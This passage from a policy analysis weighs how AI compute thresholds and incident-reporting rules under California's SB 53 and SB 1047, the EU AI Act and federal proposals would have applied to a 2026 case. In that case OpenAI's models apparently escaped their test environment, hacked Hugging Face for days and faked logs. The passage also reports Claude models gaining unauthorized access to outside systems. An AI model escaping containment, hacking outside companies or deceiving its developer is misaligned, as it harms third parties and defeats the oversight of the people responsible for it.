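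The compute threshold excluded the hack only if every model involved was trained with 10^26 FLOP or less. In that case, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the hack, however badly the models had deceived the company. But even with a threshold of 10^20 FLOP, three of the four kinds of reportable incident would have been ruled out, because nobody is known to have been hurt.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

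Scott Wiener, who was then running for Congress, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the hack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". In July he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong.

SB 1047 and SB 53 shared a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but SB 1047 would have covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, an amount that would have risen with inflation each year from 2026. A training run slightly above 10^26 FLOP might have cost less than that, so SB 53 could cover a model that SB 1047 would have exempted.

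The bill would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition by January 2027 and every year after that. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the original definition would have stayed in effect if the agency missed the deadline. The hack came about six months before that deadline, so the original definition would very probably still have applied. If OpenAI's models were too small for SB 53, they were almost certainly too small for SB 1047.

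If the models were large enough, Wiener has a better case, because SB 1047 would have required more of OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that the bill would have led to mandatory audits and obliged companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. These duties would have applied before anything went wrong, regardless of how the law defined an incident.

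It is less clear that the bill's requirements would have prevented the hack. The bill required yearly audits from January 2026, but a company could have complied without finishing its first audit by July. It also required developers to be able to shut their models down, but a developer has to know something is wrong before it does so. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

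An earlier draft from the California Legislature would have required developers to report every AI safety incident that affected a covered model, not just "critical" incidents. But the requirement still depended on the model being covered. So Wiener may be right that SB 1047 would have done more about the hack, but its compute threshold gave it no advantage over SB 53.

### What a mandatory report would have added

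A report under SB 53 can be short. The state's form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use. The report is exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized summary of incidents until January 2027.

OpenAI told the public more than that, and did so before the law would have required it to report to the state. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to a Politico article quoted in the California Assembly's paper. If OpenAI had discovered it on the first day, a report would have been due on 24 July, three days after the company's public disclosure. A spokesperson said OpenAI had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

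But a company that discloses voluntarily can choose what to disclose. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, ending on 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting something irregular in May. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate whether its safeguards had worked. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident from May, which the company had not made public, in which agents had hijacked a German website.

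A broader law, requiring a report within 15 days whenever a model got out of its test environment, might have given California an earlier warning. If OpenAI detected such an escape in May, the state would have received the report by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. The Office of Emergency Services might still not have done anything useful with the report.

The legislature seems to have wanted this kind of warning. It wrote in SB 53's findings that incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". A model that can break out of a test and hack a company clearly has such capabilities, but most of the law's definition of an incident applies only after somebody has been hurt. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and conclude that California needs to make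 sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The hack is also relevant to whether developers prepare for a duty before they need it. On 28 May, in the framework it wrote for regulators, OpenAI published its plan for detecting and investigating safety incidents. Six weeks later, its models spent several days attacking Hugging Face, which noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

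### Which change would have required a report

If California had lowered its threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the level in the EU's AI Act, and changed nothing else, the models that hacked Hugging Face would almost certainly have counted as frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-4 was probably above that level in 2023. But OpenAI would have had to report the hack only if faking the logs counted as deception that materially increased catastrophic risk, which the state would still have had to show.

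For this incident, the definition mattered more than the threshold. If the legislature had kept 10^26 but broadened the definition to include any case in which a model breaks into an outside company's systems without permission, OpenAI would have had to report the hack as long as any of the models involved was above the threshold. It seems more likely than not that at least one was.

The threshold may matter more for Anthropic. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Since most of the company's 2026 models are below 10^26 FLOP, a broader definition alone might not have made any of these incidents reportable. To be sure of receiving reports from both companies, California would have had to change both the definition and the threshold.

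Companies in California already have to disclose when someone hacks them and steals personal data, whether or not anybody is hurt, but no comparable rule makes an AI developer disclose that its model did the hacking. According to the governor's announcement, there have been "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped their tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The Office of Emergency Services reasonably argues that it should not have to read about every security problem at an AI company, but it could read a few dozen short reports a year without much trouble. OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

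## Who can change a threshold, and whether they do

The European Commission and the South Korean government can change their thresholds without a new law, but California's officials can only recommend a change to the legislature. Nobody has yet used a power to revise one of these thresholds. In December 2026 the EU's threshold was still 10^25 FLOP and California's was still 10^26, although the largest known training run had grown about tenfold since the EU adopted its number.

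| Measure | Who can change the number | Who else has a say | Changed by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Parliament and member governments can object | No |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Secretary of Commerce | Three other department heads and the Director of National Intelligence, as advisers | No; Trump revoked the order |
| California SB 1047 | Government Operations Agency, every year from 2027 | Board of Frontier Models must approve | Never became law |
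| California SB 53 | Legislature | Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Government, by amending its decree | No vote of the National Assembly needed | No |

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act, a binding rule that it writes under authority from an EU law. Under Article 51(3), which Heim and Koessler quote, it "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", so it has a duty to update the threshold as well as the power. The Commission has not changed the threshold, but its 2025 guidelines specified which compute counts toward it. A developer that must count the compute used to generate synthetic data it discarded reaches 10^25 FLOP sooner, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for that developer.

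Biden ordered the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies had to report and then to update the definition regularly. Heim and Koessler thought officials should check at least every couple of months whether the threshold needed changing. The department's draft rule of September 2024 kept Biden's interim threshold of 10^26. The department never finished its first definition, so the interim threshold applied for all fifteen months the order was in force.

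### How California gave up the power

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have given the state's officials more authority than they have now. The Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute threshold every year, and would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models that seemed reasonably likely to cause critical harm. A new nine-member board, including experts in weapons and AI safety, would have had to approve each change.

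The agency's power to lower the threshold would have had little practical effect, because the bill also exempted any model that cost $100 million or less to train. The agency could not change that figure, which would only have risen with inflation. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and a run of 10^26 about $70 million. Cutting the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore have added no models to the bill's coverage.

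An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General issue regulations adjusting the definition of a covered developer. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

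Suppose the department recommends a new number in that report and the legislature agrees. A bill signed in September 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. If training compute grows fourfold a year, in that time it grows by a factor of:

4^(27/12) ≈ 23

Over the same period, even a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 12.

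Legislators had reasons to keep the power to change the threshold. An Attorney General with that power could extend the law to companies they never meant to cover, and companies would lose a fixed number to plan around. But a legislature that keeps all the power has to find time for a technical adjustment every year or two.

In comments on the draft of California's 2025 expert report, LawAI, a research group that works on AI law, recommended that definitions be reviewed periodically and updated by a body with the necessary information and expertise. SB 53 provides for the reviews, but the department that conducts them can only recommend changes. Developers also don't have to tell the state how much compute they used, so the department may have to base its recommended threshold on the same outside estimates everyone else uses.

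### Whether the number should go up or down

Heim and Koessler show that efficiency gains can give an official reason to either lower or raise a threshold. If developers need less compute for the same capability, lowering the threshold at the same pace keeps it at a constant level of capability. But the same gains let startups and university groups reach that capability too. With a falling threshold, the regulator would have to oversee more and more of them, which is a reason to raise it.

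The EU's threshold illustrates how far apart the two answers can be. In May 2024 it was about a fifth of the largest known training run. To keep it at a fifth of the largest known run now, the Commission would have to raise it to about 10^26. To keep it at the same capability, assuming a threefold efficiency gain each year, the Commission would have to lower it to:

10^25 ÷ 3^2.6 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

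The two results differ by a factor of about 170, even with the lowest of the main efficiency estimates. At the lower number, the presumption of systemic risk could apply to hundreds of models.

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of developments that could require a new threshold. Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware reflects a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more companies afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but they do not change what the resulting model can do. A regulator can reasonably raise the threshold to spare those companies, as long as it admits it is accepting more risk.

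Heim and Koessler read the Act as aimed at models at or above the frontier at any given time. If they are right, the Commission should have been raising the threshold. Their reading fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models. It fits less well with the purpose of preventing serious harm, because a model does not become safer when someone trains a larger one.

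Even a regulator who cares only about danger need not lower the threshold as fast as efficiency improves. Heim and Koessler treat that rate as an upper limit, because society can adapt. If software companies fix the flaws that a 2024 model could exploit, an equally capable model is less useful to a hacker in 2027. A regulator may also learn that it was too cautious. People have used GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 for years without a known catastrophe, which is some evidence that models of that ability are not catastrophically dangerous. We can infer little from it about a newer and more capable model trained with the same compute.

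### The limits on exporting supercomputers

The US government faced a similar choice over exports of fast computers, and it kept raising the limit. Companies needed a licence to sell a computer above a certain speed to many countries, because the buyer might use it to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. These limits applied to about fifty countries, including China, Russia and India:

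| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Officials did not change the limits for almost four years, then raised them five times in thirty months. The civilian limit was then 27 times its 1995 level.

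In 1997, Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling certain countries any computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), and made the president wait six months before raising that level. By 1999, ordinary computers had reached it. President Clinton announced an increase that July, but before it could take effect, Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded the old level, and advertised it as a supercomputer that the government classed as a weapon. Congress later cut the wait to sixty days.

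The limit also did not cover some of the computing power that worried officials. In 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, concluded that the controls were ineffective, partly because a buyer could link many slower machines into a powerful cluster. Similarly, an AI developer could use better methods to train a frontier model with less than 10^26 FLOP.

Exporters lost sales whenever the limit fell behind the market, so they had good reason to lobby for each increase. AI companies have a similar reason to want higher thresholds, though Anthropic has lobbied for a lower one. The precedent suggests that officials who can change a threshold will do so once enough companies complain, and will usually raise it.

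But raising a limit on hardware permitted a smaller increase in capability than raising an AI threshold would. A 7,000-MTOPS computer could do roughly the same calculations in 2002 as in 1995, so officials had a fair idea of what they were allowing buyers to do. Because AI training methods keep improving, a regulator who raised the threshold to keep up with growing training runs would exempt models far more capable than any the law first exempted.

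### A lower threshold for large developers only

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations mainly for the US federal government. The framework proposes combining a lower compute threshold with a condition about the developer's size. The duties would apply to a company only if it develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

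The duties would be heavier than SB 53's. Developers would have to publish a risk report every six months and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic expects that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and adding a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, in the post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., said the bill would eventually apply to startups. He also expects smaller firms to find the costs harder to bear than large ones will.

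The size condition answers most of this objection. Imagine a startup that has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, earns $40 million a year and spends $150 million on research. It would be exempt, and it would stay exempt if it trained a model ten times as large. If its revenue and research spending both tripled every year, spending would bring it under the law first, after:

log(1,000 ÷ 150) ÷ log(3) = 1.7 years

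Sacks is right that a successful startup would eventually be covered. But by then it would be spending a billion dollars a year on research, and a $10 million compliance programme would cost one percent of that. Contrary to his prediction, the rule would favour small firms, because only large ones would have to pay for evaluators.

Few companies now meet both conditions. Chen Yuli, writing for the Chinese business site Huxiu, counted five: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That count may be too low, since it leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified twelve developers with models at or above 10^25 FLOP, so the size condition probably exempts several companies that a compute threshold alone would cover.

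Sacks has a better case if Congress drafts the rule carelessly. Many software companies build products by fine-tuning an open model such as Llama 3.1, which is above 10^25 FLOP. If a company with large AI revenue counted as the developer of any model it fine-tuned, the law could cover much of the software industry. The short definition in Anthropic's framework does not address this situation. Congress could solve the problem by copying the EU's one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model.

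The bill also has to include the size condition. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That suggests Anthropic meant to keep the condition. Without it, a startup with a single large model would have the same duties as Google, and the objection would be strong.

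Sacks also objects that 10^25 is far below the frontier, according to EconoTimes. That would be a good reason to raise the threshold if models trained with much less compute were always much weaker. But a threshold of 10^26 would exclude some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026, regardless of the size of the company that made them.

The exact compute threshold matters much less if a law also has a company-size condition. At 2024 prices, a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research could pay for a 10^25 FLOP training run with 0.7 percent of that budget. Nearly any company of that size that trains its own general-purpose models would be above the threshold. The threshold mainly excludes companies that spend heavily on AI but train only small models, such as a bank with a large fraud-detection team.

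Dollar thresholds also become outdated. Anthropic would adjust the $500 million for inflation, but AI revenue and research budgets are growing much faster than prices. In a few years, a middling developer may spend a billion dollars on research, and the agency that reviewed the criteria would have to decide whether to raise that figure as well.

### Thresholds that move by themselves

Lawmakers could also write the law so that the threshold updates automatically. Heim and Koessler describe a rule that would keep it at one-tenth of the training compute of the model that used the most. If that model is Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If another company has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26 FLOP.

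If a threshold rose automatically with the largest training runs, a developer planning a run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP would need to know the size of those runs to tell whether the law covered its model. Most leading companies keep their compute totals secret, so the developer could not find out unless the regulator announced a figure. A competitor's larger run could also change the answer during training, so developers could no longer work out their duties beforehand. The rising threshold would also exempt models that were no less dangerous than before. Heim and Koessler would still let regulators override the automatic number.

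The threshold could instead use effective compute, which adjusts the count for better methods. Suppose that a developer's methods are ten times as efficient as those behind GPT-4. If it trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, the model has an effective compute of 10^26, measured in GPT-4's terms. In principle, such a threshold would not become easier to avoid as efficiency improved. But somebody has to determine the multiplier, and researchers' estimates of the yearly gain run from 3 to 60. Over two years those rates give multipliers of:

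3^2 = 9 and 60^2 = 3,600

Experts disagree so much that a company could find one to support almost any total. Heim and Koessler add that researchers have not agreed on which performance test to use or when to apply it. A technical measure such as a model's prediction error is easier to use but is a weaker indicator of danger.

A bill reported in December 2026 would replace the fixed compute threshold with a rule covering the five fastest-moving AI laboratories. Because the rule ranks laboratories, it would always cover some of them, and it would become outdated much less easily than a 10^26 threshold. But if six laboratories had equally dangerous models, the law would exempt one of them. If only two did, it would still cover three others without good reason.

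The law's effect would depend heavily on how it defined speed. If it ranked laboratories by how quickly their models improved, a laboratory that already had the most dangerous model could avoid the law's duties by slowing down. The model would still exist, though some supporters might welcome the incentive to slow down. A laboratory near fifth place would also find it hard to plan, because its duties would depend on its competitors' progress.

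### What Congress and California are considering

The June framework and the October draft differ over who could update the rules. In the framework, Anthropic recommended a yearly agency review and possibly agency rulemaking as the technology advanced, with safeguards against too much discretion. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for the evaluators who check models or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also displace state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could then strengthen the rules.

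The draft also makes it hard for the government to stop a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Chen observes that no publicly known AI incident has caused that much harm. In any of those incidents, the government could have used this power only by showing that much worse harm was imminent.

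Anthropic had practical reasons to limit the government's discretion, because an official who can change a threshold or block a model can use that power to punish a company. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. But court review of an agency's decisions could guard against such abuse without Congress forbidding the agency to update its rules, and Anthropic had suggested that kind of safeguard in June. After the criticism, Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws.

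The main alternative in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support it. Like Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act would require outside evaluators to assess developers, but it would also subject the evaluators to standards or licensing. Hashim considers it much stronger overall, though he prefers Anthropic's provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

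In California, the pressure for change has come mostly from the Hugging Face hack, after which even OpenAI asked for a stronger law. The state's November review recommended baseline standards for all AI companies. If the legislature adopted them, they would apply regardless of compute, and the threshold would matter only for any extra duties that remained above it. The review also proposed broader incident reporting, which would still miss models below 10^26 unless the threshold changed too.

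Both federal bills, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, would displace state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. If Congress passed either in 2027, the Department of Technology's first recommendations could concern a threshold that no longer had legal effect.
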